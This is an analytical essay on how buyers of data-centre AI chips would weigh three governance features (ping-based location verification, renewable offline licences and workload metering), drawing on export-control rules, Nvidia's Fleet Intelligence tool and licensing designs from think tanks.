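# How buyer aversion differs across location verification, offline licensing and workload metering on AI chips

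## What are the three features, and what does each ask of a buyer?

A data-centre AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning, chiefly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Most such chips descend from the graphics processing unit, and people in the industry still call them GPUs. The American company Nvidia leads the market, and most research on this subject uses its H100 as the example. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, and the companies that train the most capable AI models may use more than 100,000 of these chips at once. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A few companies in the United States and allied countries control their manufacture, including Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC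 in Taiwan, which fabricates them, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022. The chips have both civilian and military uses, and officials fear that an adversary could use them for weapons design, mass surveillance or cyberattacks. BIS has widened the rules several times, and the latest expansion took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the US, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS chose those countries because of the risk of diversion, the movement of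 a chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. The rule also covers data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around the existing restrictions by renting chips remotely in third countries.

Rules of this kind depend on knowing where chips go, and officials mostly do not know. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports in its working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that neither exporters nor BIS have a reliable way to learn who holds a chip once it has left the country. A smuggler can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them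 in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. When officials cannot tell a smuggler from an honest cloud company, they put both through the same process, which delays the honest company.

### The case for building checks into the chip

The proposed remedy is hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in the chip, or in the equipment and software around it, that let an outside party check or limit the chip's location or use. A chip sold with such a feature is a governed chip, and one without any is ungoverned, whether because it is older, its maker is outside the rules, or it was resold unofficially.

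CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argues that if a chip can prove something about its location or use, a government can permit sales it would otherwise refuse and restrict particular users instead of whole countries. O'Gara and colleagues apply this argument to third countries through which smugglers route chips. Reliable location reports might spare those countries new controls. They are more cautious about undoing existing controls, since a government would need extremely high confidence and would probably keep other layers of defence anyway. The main benefit an honest buyer can expect from accepting a feature is therefore avoiding a future restriction, which is hard to write into a sales contract. To make this benefit more certain, CNAS wants the Commerce Department to define a set of features that would exempt a chip from new restrictions. BIS asked for proposals of roughly this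 sort in October 2023.

The first objection is about trust. CNAS's own cautionary example is the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency device with a built-in back door that let officials read private data. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a regulator with too much information and too much power over chips could hinder legitimate business or infringe on personal freedom. Buyers of governed chips are also treated as possible attackers. Chip security has historically protected the owner against outsiders, but these features must withstand attacks by the owner, who has the chip in hand and may have a laboratory.

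### Three features, three costs

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its seller or a regulator expects it to be. In the ping-based version, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* illustrates this with a chip bound for Malaysia. Pinging it from a nearby server cannot reveal the chip's address, but can rule out that it is much further away. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it an advantage that the method may reveal only a general location. The buyer gives up the privacy of the site, since someone outside learns roughly where the chips are and can notice if they move.

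Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid, renewable licence. This licence is a digital key, unrelated to the export licence that BIS grants. It authorises a set amount of computation, after which the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads another key. The key can arrive without a network connection, which suits sites that keep their chips off the internet. The buyer has to disclose very little but becomes dependent on the issuer, which can idle equipment the buyer has already paid for by refusing to renew the licence or renewing it late. Critics therefore call this a kill switch, a means by which someone other than the owner can disable a chip remotely. The effect is similar, though a licence works by running out and needs no command from outside.

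Workload metering measures and reports what a chip computes. The simplest form reports a total, such as operations performed, electricity consumed or clock cycles elapsed. Measuring traffic between chips reveals a little more, because heavy traffic suggests that many of them are working on one large training run. The most detailed form could report which data went into a model or which training techniques its developer used. More detailed metering exposes more about the buyer, from how busy its chips are to its trade secrets. Designers hope to reduce this exposure with attestation, in which a chip provides a cryptographically signed statement about its identity or state. Attestation could confirm a claim about the work without the buyer handing over its code or data.

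A licence scheme also includes a meter, since the chip has to detect when its allowance has run out. But the meter's count can stay inside the chip, and the buyer loses little privacy until someone else receives it.

| Feature | What leaves the buyer's premises | Who receives it | What happens when the check fails | Can it stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Signed, timed replies that bound the chip's distance from known servers | Whoever runs the servers: the chipmaker, a regulator or a contractor | The location stays unproved, and the regulator may inquire or assume the worst | Not by itself |
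| Offline licensing | At minimum, a renewal request that identifies the chip | The licence issuer: the chipmaker or a regulator | The chip slows sharply or stops until a new licence arrives | Yes, by design |
| Workload metering | Anything from a total of operations to details of data and program | A regulator, an auditor, a treaty partner or the chipmaker | A mismatch between report and declaration leads to questions or penalties | Not by itself |

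The last column needs a qualification. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports ping-based checks, stresses that the software could not slow or disable a chip, even one that had moved. That is true of the ping, but O'Gara and colleagues also describe a design that might also be called location verification, in which the chip works out its own position and restricts itself inside a forbidden area. CNAS also envisages withholding an operating licence from a user who refuses a legally required verification, so any location check or meter could be used to stop the chip.

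A sensible buyer will therefore consider what a feature could become. CNAS sees it as an advantage that governments could install the mechanisms now, leave them idle, and later change policy through a software update. But this flexibility also means that the buyer cannot know at the time of purchase what the chip will eventually require, so some of the resistance to a mild feature may be resistance to what it could later become.

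### What exists and what is still a design

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. It gives the three features different ratings.

Location checks are the furthest along. Ansari rates the software version near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. He cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer reports successful demonstrations on H100 chips. Nvidia now offers a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of chips for BIS audits, according to the news agency report *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026). Location checks that could withstand a determined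 owner with physical access still require research.

Metering already exists in a weak form. The H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power consumption, and Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence streams this sort of data from a customer's site to Nvidia's cloud. Companies that rent chips already share coarse figures, because cloud providers log chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing. None of this would satisfy a regulator facing a dishonest owner, since engineers built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an assessment that found no functional prototype of a tamper-resistant meter.

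Offline licensing for AI chips exists only as proposals. One design from the think tank RAND would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain chip functions. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could build adequately secure hardware in 18 months to four years, and Ansari allows another four years for such chips to spread widely. Ansari also quotes other researchers who call hardware-based remote enforcement "highly speculative". When Nvidia presented its monitoring service as an opt-in tool, it said its GPUs contain no kill switches, back doors or hardware tracking technology.

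Buyers have thus been able to react to actual offers of location checks and coarse usage reports, but nobody has yet had to decide whether to buy an AI chip that stops working when its licence expires.

### Buyer aversion as a price

Buyer aversion here means the price cut that would make a buyer indifferent between a chip with a feature and the same chip without it. A price makes it easier to compare features than words like "resistance" and "concern" do. If *W*₀ is the most a buyer would pay for the plain chip and *W*₁ the most the same buyer would pay for the chip with the feature, then aversion is *A* = *W*₀ − *W*₁.

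In a hypothetical example, a cloud company would pay up to $30,000 for a chip and up to $28,500 for the same chip with a location check, so its aversion to the check is $1,500, or 5%. If the check would help the company recover stolen equipment, it might instead pay up to $30,500 for the chip with the check. Its aversion would then be minus $500, meaning that it wants the feature.

A company may accept a feature without wanting it. In an interview with the trade magazine CRN (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, promised to adopt Nvidia's tool if doing so helps customers get approval for chips. His promise shows only that aversion to the tool is less than the value of the approval. That value could be enormous for a company that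 otherwise gets no chips, so the aversion could still be large.

By the same reasoning, a buyer stays with the governed chip as long as *A* is smaller than *S*, the advantage that the plain chip would have, after allowing for price, over the best ungoverned chip the buyer could get. Even a feature that buyers dislike intensely may therefore drive nobody away while the ungoverned alternatives are poor, but once they are nearly as good, a mildly disliked feature may lose the seller many sales.

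Lobbying by chipmakers can be mistaken for buyer aversion, but chipmakers have their own reasons to oppose a mandate, including engineering costs, delay and lost sales. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and cosponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. This dispute is about what sellers can build, so it is not evidence of what buyers would pay. A chipmaker's forecast of lost customers deserves more attention, because sellers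 know their customers, but the chipmaker has a stake in the answer.

The other is an instruction from a government to its own companies. A firm that cancels an order because officials told it to may have had no objection of its own. A discount on the chip would win the firm back only if it also compensated the firm for defying the state. Counting the cancellation as buyer aversion would attribute the government's preferences to the firm.

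Aversion matters because when a buyer turns to ungoverned chips, the regulator loses track of where that buyer's chips are and any influence over their use. Smugglers also become harder to spot. A large stock of ungoverned chips is a reason to look closer if nearly every low-risk buyer, meaning one with no intention of diverting chips or using them for work that the rules aim to prevent, holds governed ones, but it is weaker evidence if half of the honest market has gone ungoverned to avoid the nuisance. CNAS already worries that broad export controls push foreign firms to drop American suppliers, and an unpopular feature could have the same effect. O'Gara and colleagues point out that factories are making growing numbers of chips without such mechanisms, so each year of delay enlarges the stock available to reluctant buyers.

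### The evidence on resistance

No published survey or choice experiment asks buyers to compare the three features directly. Any ranking has to come from less direct evidence.

Purchases would be the best substitute, since a buyer who pays extra to avoid a feature shows how much avoiding it is worth to them. In practice, though, sellers bundle these features with others. Nvidia's service combines integrity checks with alerts about failing hardware, and a company that installs it may care only about the alerts. When a seller requires buyers to accept a feature, adoption shows only that they considered the chip worth having even with that feature.

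Public statements are plentiful and easy to make, but also easy to misread. Rudometkin called the new American rules "another hurdle" in the same interview that contained the promise to adopt the location tool, and anyone tallying objections carelessly would count annoyance at export paperwork as opposition to location checks. Companies also have motives to slant what they say. One that hopes for an export approval will sound willing, and one with something to hide can cite privacy as its objection.

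Comparing what lawmakers ask for with what survives bargaining over legislation allows some inferences about buyer aversion. In the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) proposed both circuitry to prove a chip's location and time-limited licences. A draft of the Chip Security Act posted by the House Rules Committee names on-site audits, periodic certifications and ping-based checks among the acceptable mechanisms. This evidence is limited because chipmakers and advocates do most of the bargaining, while many of the buyers are abroad and have no vote.

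People already buy hardware that someone else partly controls. Apple's iPhone blocks unauthorised applications, and many video games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. But phone buyers get protection against theft and malicious software in return, and Intel On Demand customers pay to gain functions, whereas an operator under offline licensing would renew its licence to keep what it already had.

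The remaining method is to reason from incentives, by working out what a given buyer stands to lose. A company that trains its own models has more to fear from a detailed meter than one that rents out chips by the hour, and a hospital that cannot tolerate an outage has more to fear from a lapsed licence. This method can cover all three features and every kind of buyer, even for chips that do not exist yet. But its results depend heavily on guesses about how likely buyers think a leak or wrongful shutdown is, and those guesses are hard to check until someone has sold the chips.

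## What does a location check reveal, and do buyers accept it?

Location verification is the only one of the three features that a chipmaker has begun to require. A location check alone reveals little, but the tool Nvidia now requires collects much more than location. Customers who accept or resist the tool are therefore reacting to everything it collects, not only to the location check.

### How a timed signal limits a chip's distance

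A chip can always take longer to answer a signal than physics requires, but never less time. Ping-based verification depends on this asymmetry. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the procedure in some detail. GeoComply sells location technology, and it wrote the paper with an advocacy group to support a mandate, but its account of the steps is uncontroversial:

1. A trusted operator sets up landmark servers at known places. The servers also ping one another, which helps the operator notice if someone has tampered with one.
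2. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, typically a fresh random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The chip signs the challenge with a private key built into its hardware. A valid signature shows that this particular chip answered.
4. The landmark measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.
5. The operator converts that time into a maximum distance and draws a circle of that radius around the landmark. With several landmarks, the chip must be where the circles overlap.

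The conversion in the last step is simple. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the speed of the signal, then the distance *d* satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

where the division by two reflects that the signal travels out and back. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the radius to 1,000 km. The smaller figure assumes that the signal really went through fibre. A well-funded smuggler could use microwave radio links, where signals travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum, so a cautious regulator would rely on the larger one.

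Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be in Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal would take at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back at the speed of light. A 10-millisecond reply therefore shows that the chip is not in a Chinese data centre, but it could still be in Jakarta, Bangkok or Ho Chi Minh City instead of Malaysia.

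Real replies are slower than the ideal because, according to GeoComply, cables go around mountains and undersea obstacles, networks get congested, and data centres add internal delays. The chip's signing time adds further delay, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre radius. These delays all enlarge the circle, so they can leave a truthfully reported location unproved, but they cannot make a distant chip look near.

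Some older systems estimate how far away a server is instead of setting a limit on how far away it can be. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a paper on checking where cloud servers run, describes one that had landmarks (machines at known locations) ping each other, fitted a line relating delay to distance, and used that line to interpret a server's delay. The estimate is more precise than a limit, but it is reliable only if the target's network behaves like the landmarks' networks, which is a poor assumption when the target may belong to a smuggler.

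A smuggler who delays the replies only makes the chip look further away. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a possible region covering half the globe is itself suspicious. A smuggler could make the chip look near by extracting its private key and putting the key in another device close to the landmark. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the key is on the chip itself, according to Nvidia's documents, and is very small and difficult to remove.

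The asymmetry also lets an honest buyer limit how much it discloses to some extent. An operator whose chips sit 30 km from a landmark could delay each reply enough that the circle of possible locations covered the whole country but still excluded China. A regulator who only wanted to know that the chips had not reached China could allow this and still get that information.

### What the operator of the servers learns

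A bare check shows whoever runs the landmarks roughly which region each chip is in. It also identifies the chip, because each key belongs to a single chip. The operator can learn how many chips a buyer has enrolled by counting keys, and roughly when they are online by noting which pings go unanswered. This information is commercially useful because a cloud company's competitors would like to know how fast it is expanding and how often its machines fail.

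The data on the chip, the models it runs and the purpose of the work stay private. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that a delay-based check would reveal "nothing about what's going on inside the chip".

A regulator cannot tell from timing alone whether a chip is in the wrong place, because it also needs a record of where the chip should be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early case for delay-based checks from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests combining them with a central chip registry. The registry would stay accurate only if buyers reported when they moved or resold chips, and it could then reveal more about their business than the delay-based checks do.

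A location check also doesn't reveal who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company, or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This limit is reassuring for buyers who value privacy, but it is a serious gap for regulators, and buyers may reasonably expect pressure to fill it with more intrusive checks.

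### CSET's assessment

The fullest comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026 through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It judges physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and geolocation by whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Geolocation here includes satellite positioning and inference from network connections as well as pings.

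Feldgoise told Emily Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. The researchers then compared these two in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up leads, since someone has to check in person when a chip does not respond to a ping.

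CSET calls the cost of deployment "feasible but non-trivial". Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, so the servers alone would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is $25 to $125 per chip per year. Even the higher figure is less than half a percent of the price of a $30,000 chip, so a buyer who strongly objects to location checks is probably not objecting to this cost.

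The location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) repeats from another outlet. Even that accuracy requires a landmark very close by, with a reply through fibre in about a third of a millisecond. At 20 miles, the check cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, so a buyer in a crowded data-centre district keeps some privacy, but one with the only large facility for 50 miles around keeps very little.

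CSET expects the checks to generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but Feldgoise said the amount of smuggling they would deter is unknowable. This weakens the bargain for honest buyers, because a government that cannot tell how much diversion the checks have prevented will find it harder to justify lifting other restrictions in return.

CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chipmaker that ran them would have to report its own customers, and would lose sales whenever it did. Buyers might also prefer that their supplier not keep a running record of their chips. But BIS is a US agency, so its certification would do little to reassure a buyer who mainly worries about the American government.

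The other recommendation is to let each responsible company choose its own method during a trial period, before BIS decides whether to mandate one. An inspection reveals the exact site to a visitor on a particular day, while pings continuously reveal a rough region. If sellers let their customers choose between the two, those choices would be some of the first direct evidence of which disclosure buyers mind less.

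### What Nvidia's software collects

In December 2025, the Reuters story *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, published in The Standard, reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said it would be as accurate as other internet-based services. Nvidia announced the software that month as an optional install for customers, and made it generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence.

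On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds outside the United States. A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

Customers install a program called an agent on each machine, and it sends data to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects and why. The agent collects the machine's GPU and disk serial numbers, network addresses, software versions, storage capacity and the time of its last restart. It also collects a continuous stream of measurements, including temperature, power, memory use, hardware errors, traffic between chips and how busy each chip is.

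Some of these measurements can indicate what kind of work a chip is doing. The agent records what share of the time the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply the large tables of numbers in AI models, are active in each number format. Nvidia says activity in integer formats is important for analysing quantised inference, which means running a trained model whose numbers have been rounded to save memory. It also recommends the energy counter for finding which workloads or tenants use the most power. The location tool therefore includes a coarse workload meter, though none of these measurements contain a customer's data, prompts or model weights.

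The documentation is less clear about location. The data it lists include the machine's public internet address but no round-trip time or distance. The address usually indicates a region, but an operator can disguise it by routing traffic through another country. Sites appear in the service as "compute zones", and according to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the customer gives the agent the zone's name when enrolling a machine. Without a name, the machine appears as unassigned. The Reuters story suggests that Nvidia's servers time the agent's replies, and they might do so even though the documentation doesn't list this as data the agent collects. As documented, though, Fleet Intelligence looks more like the inventory software that CSET found insufficiently secure than like a ping-based check.

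The service also cannot prove the identity of every chip it works with. It works with several generations, but Nvidia supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin designs. An H100 can report its serial number through this service but cannot back it with a signature.

| Information | Bare ping-based check | Fleet Intelligence, as documented |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Yes, as a maximum distance from each landmark | Yes, from the internet address and the customer's own site label, possibly also from timing |
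| Identity of each chip | Yes, with a signature | Yes, with a signature only on newer chips |
| Number of chips and when they are online | Yes, for enrolled chips | Yes, including restart times |
| How busy the chips are | No | Yes |
| Type of arithmetic | No | Yes, by number format |
| Temperature, power and faults | No | Yes |
| Data, prompts and model weights | No | No |

Nvidia has taken steps that should make the tool easier to accept. The agent cannot change anything on the machine, and its source code is public, so a suspicious customer can check what it sends. According to Nvidia (2026), it also has an offline mode that writes its data to local files. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* shows that customers can change the period. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, customers using version 1.5 or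 later can also request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. The customer can decide who sees the report, although Nvidia has the underlying data either way.

Nobody outside Nvidia knows yet how much of this neoclouds must accept. Voltgrid News noted that the announcement gave no start date, named no chip models and did not specify what would happen to operators that refused. The announcement also left open whether BIS would receive data beyond its audits. A signed quarterly inventory would intrude much less on a neocloud's privacy than a continuous feed of utilisation figures, and the announcement is consistent with both.

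A neocloud differs from a company using its own chips because much of the activity the agent measures belongs to tenants. If one tenant rents a whole machine, the machine's usage figures describe that tenant's work. The tenant may object even if the neocloud does not, and the neocloud will then have to explain the arrangement or lower its price.

### Why an export approval is worth so much

The BIS remote access rule of November 2026 helps explain why a buyer might accept a location check. A neocloud based in Malaysia, or in one of the other four countries where exporters now need a licence, can no longer count on getting advanced American chips even if it can pay for them. According to Morrison Foerster, sales to qualifying American competitors are exempt as long as the exporter reports them. A Malaysian neocloud could therefore lose customers to an American rival in the same town while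 it waits for a licence.

Location evidence covers only part of what BIS wants to know, since the rule also applies to data centres that serve Chinese companies. A Chinese company can rent a chip over the internet while the chip stays where its licence says, and even a perfect location check would not detect this. A neocloud applying for a licence will therefore probably have to disclose something about its customers too. Nvidia's announcement does not promise that companies using Fleet Intelligence will get approval.

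An earlier BIS authorisation for foreign buyers offered a firmer bargain. National Validated End User status, as described in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, was open only to applicants who could verify that their chips had not left the destination country, and BIS named delay-based checks as one acceptable method. Under terms like these, a buyer knows in advance what the disclosure is for and can weigh it against a definite benefit.

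### What customers have said

The clearest reaction comes from Rudometkin, the reseller who promised to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped to win approvals. His complaint was about the BIS rule. He told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening and background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". His own company has a hub in Malaysia. But he approved of extra safeguards to weed out bad actors.

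The main burden Rudometkin described was time, and he did not mention privacy. If other firms in the region think the same way, they would welcome a location check that shortened the licensing process, but would dislike one that added another form to the existing ones, for the same reason that they dislike the rule. However, Rudometkin sells hardware, and his customers would be disclosing their sites and usage. He has more to gain from a completed sale than to lose from their disclosures.

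Nvidia's own account of its early users is favourable, as one would expect. The cloud company Lambda and the data-centre operator IREN tried the service before its general release. Chuan Li, Lambda's chief scientific officer, praised it for showing the state of the whole fleet, catching failures early and being easy to set up, but did not mention location. His statement is evidence that the monitoring is useful to an operator and that sending the data to Nvidia did not deter Lambda.

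Evidence of resistance is mostly indirect. Transformer reported that Nvidia worried about losing overseas customers' trust if its chips were associated with tracking, and China's cybersecurity regulator questioned the company about possible back doors after American politicians called for location checks. The chip industry has also opposed a legal mandate. Bloomberg described the new requirement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

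The shift suggests that Nvidia doesn't expect location checks to drive away many neoclouds, since it would otherwise be reluctant to impose them without a law. But Nvidia made the announcement just before its chief executive faced questions in Congress about smuggled chips, and it may have accepted some lost sales to avoid harsher legislation. It also chose customers who would find it hard to refuse, because many of them need its help to get through the licensing process.

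### Buyers who want to prove a location

Some companies want location checks for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Many organisations must keep certain data within a particular country (data residency), and they usually have to trust the cloud provider about where their data goes. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) explains that proof of a server's location can help a client to justify sensitive transactions, including those subject to data-sovereignty rules. One method it reviews establishes that a machine is inside a given region by timing signals from trusted servers, and CSET recommends essentially the same method for AI chips.

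In this market, the tenant wants proof of location and the neocloud supplies it. A European hospital might pay more for computing that demonstrably takes place in Europe, so a neocloud could favor a location check for commercial reasons, whatever its view of export controls.

A chip's location would show where a computation happened, but not where the results or backups went. *GeoFINDR* warns against trying to locate data at all, because cloud systems routinely duplicate it and people can carry copies elsewhere, so its method verifies only where a customer's rented machine is running. A check accurate to 20 miles could also fail to show which side of a border a data centre is on.

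O'Gara and colleagues suggest that accurate location reports could also make compliance easier for chip owners by letting them show regulators that their chips have not gone to restricted entities. An owner suspected of smuggling has few other inexpensive ways to clear itself besides inviting inspectors in.

These buyers want a proof they can show to someone of their choosing. A neocloud may be happy to send a signed location report to a hospital but resent a system that lets an American agency query its chips at any time, even though the physics is the same in both cases. Aversion to location verification therefore depends heavily on who receives the result, and a buyer who is enthusiastic about residency proofs will not necessarily welcome government checks.

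### How much adoption shows

The 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covered by November 2026 are better evidence of acceptance than any that join because of the requirement, because Nvidia had offered the service as optional. But they show acceptance of the whole bundle. Let *A*ₗ be an operator's aversion to disclosing locations, *A*ᵤ its aversion to disclosing usage, and *B* the value it places on the health monitoring. Since the service is free, an operator that installs it voluntarily reveals that

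*A*ₗ + *A*ᵤ ≤ *B*

leaving aside the effort of installation. If the monitoring is worth $300 per chip, the operator's combined aversion is at most $300 per chip, which is a fairly tight limit on a $30,000 product.

Under a requirement, the operator also compares the governed chip with the best ungoverned alternative. If *S* is again the advantage that the plain chip would have over that alternative, installation now shows only that

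*A*ₗ + *A*ᵤ ≤ *B* + *S*

If *S* is $8,000, the same installation is compatible with a combined aversion of up to $8,300. Full compliance among non-US neoclouds would therefore be weak evidence about how averse they are.

Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia has not published the total number of chips in use, so nobody can tell what share the voluntary figure of 100,000 represents. That figure is smaller than the hundreds of thousands of GPUs Nvidia runs in its own cloud service. The first operators to install an optional tool are also likely to be those who mind it least, and those who declined might object much more strongly.

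The announced requirement covers only neoclouds outside the United States, so they can be compared with buyers for whom the tool is optional: American neoclouds and foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. If these buyers keep enrolling machines at a steady rate, they evidently consider the health monitoring worth the disclosure. The neoclouds that must use the tool will show their attitude to it by whether they enrol machines that the requirement does not cover and whether they shorten the period for which Nvidia keeps their data.

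## What does a licence that must be renewed put at risk?

Under offline licensing, the issuer can idle a buyer's whole fleet just by failing to send a renewed licence file. A buyer that accepts a location check reveals roughly where its chips are, but the chips keep working.

### How a licence switches a chip on

CNAS and RAND both proposed offline licensing in January 2024. A few months later, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version simple enough that chipmakers might send it to existing chips within a year as an update to their firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. It measures use in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can already count them. It works as follows:

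1. Each chip has a unique identity number, which the owner can read but cannot easily change. The owner sends these numbers to the regulator, by email if necessary.
2. If the regulator approves the owner, it writes a licence for each chip. This is a small file that names the chip, carries a serial number and grants a certain number of clock cycles. The regulator signs it with a private key.
3. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance makes sense, and that the signature is the regulator's.
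4. The chip records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the same licence twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance. It then works normally while the allowance counts down.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it has none, it displays an error message and refuses to compute until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the clock speed of an H100, it would last a little under seven days.

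Some design details would matter to an honest owner. The chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so a power cut on the first day of a seven-day licence wastes the other six. The chip also needs tamper-resistant memory to record which licences it has used, of which it may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each licence used up one bit and 100 were free, licences would have to average at least 18 days for the chip to last five years. For chips without such memory, Petrie suggests asking the regulator for permission at every restart.

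RAND's version is slightly gentler, cutting performance to 1% when the licence expires. RAND also recommended comparing several meter readings to detect tampering. Petrie adds that a failed comparison would have to carry a penalty, such as cancelling the rest of the licence. An honest owner with a faulty sensor would suffer the same penalty.

Petrie expects approved owners to find licensing fairly unobtrusive, since software could handle most of the reporting and loading of licences. He thinks they would probably prefer it to a system that let regulators monitor and control their chips remotely. This is one of the few explicit comparisons between features, and it suggests that buyers would mind licensing less than intrusive monitoring. But Petrie is a designer guessing at what buyers want, and the alternative he describes includes remote control as well as monitoring.

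### An off-switch in thousands of pieces

An attacker with a good laboratory might defeat the firmware version by attacking a single component. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check across the chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control some minor but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would stop it from running without a recent licence. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

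Each block generates a random number, and the issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers on. This makes the design harder to cheat, but it also makes recovering from a power cut harder. Under the firmware version, an owner can keep spare licences in the chip's memory and use them to restart. With this design, nobody can sign a licence in advance because the random number does not exist yet. A data centre that lost power would need new licences from the issuer before its chips could do any work.

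Petrie also acknowledges that a design flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work, and that a broken network connection could keep licences from arriving. If someone destroyed every copy of the issuer's keys, all the chips would stop permanently. Petrie's precautions include backup keys in several places, licences that last for days, and satellite links or couriers for emergencies. The blocks must also send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which may worry operators who isolate their machines to prevent leaks.

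Both versions are dead man's switches, which stop the chip unless someone acts to keep it running. Petrie chose this approach because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded room. An honest owner's chips also stop, both when the issuer refuses a licence and when it is late, short of staff or closed for a holiday.

### Why this differs from a privacy concern

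When a licence must be renewed, the buyer has to rely on the issuer's decision to renew it after the buyer has paid for the chips. Engineers can reduce what a location check or meter reveals, and a buyer can inspect the software to see what it sends, but cryptography cannot make an issuer sign the next licence.

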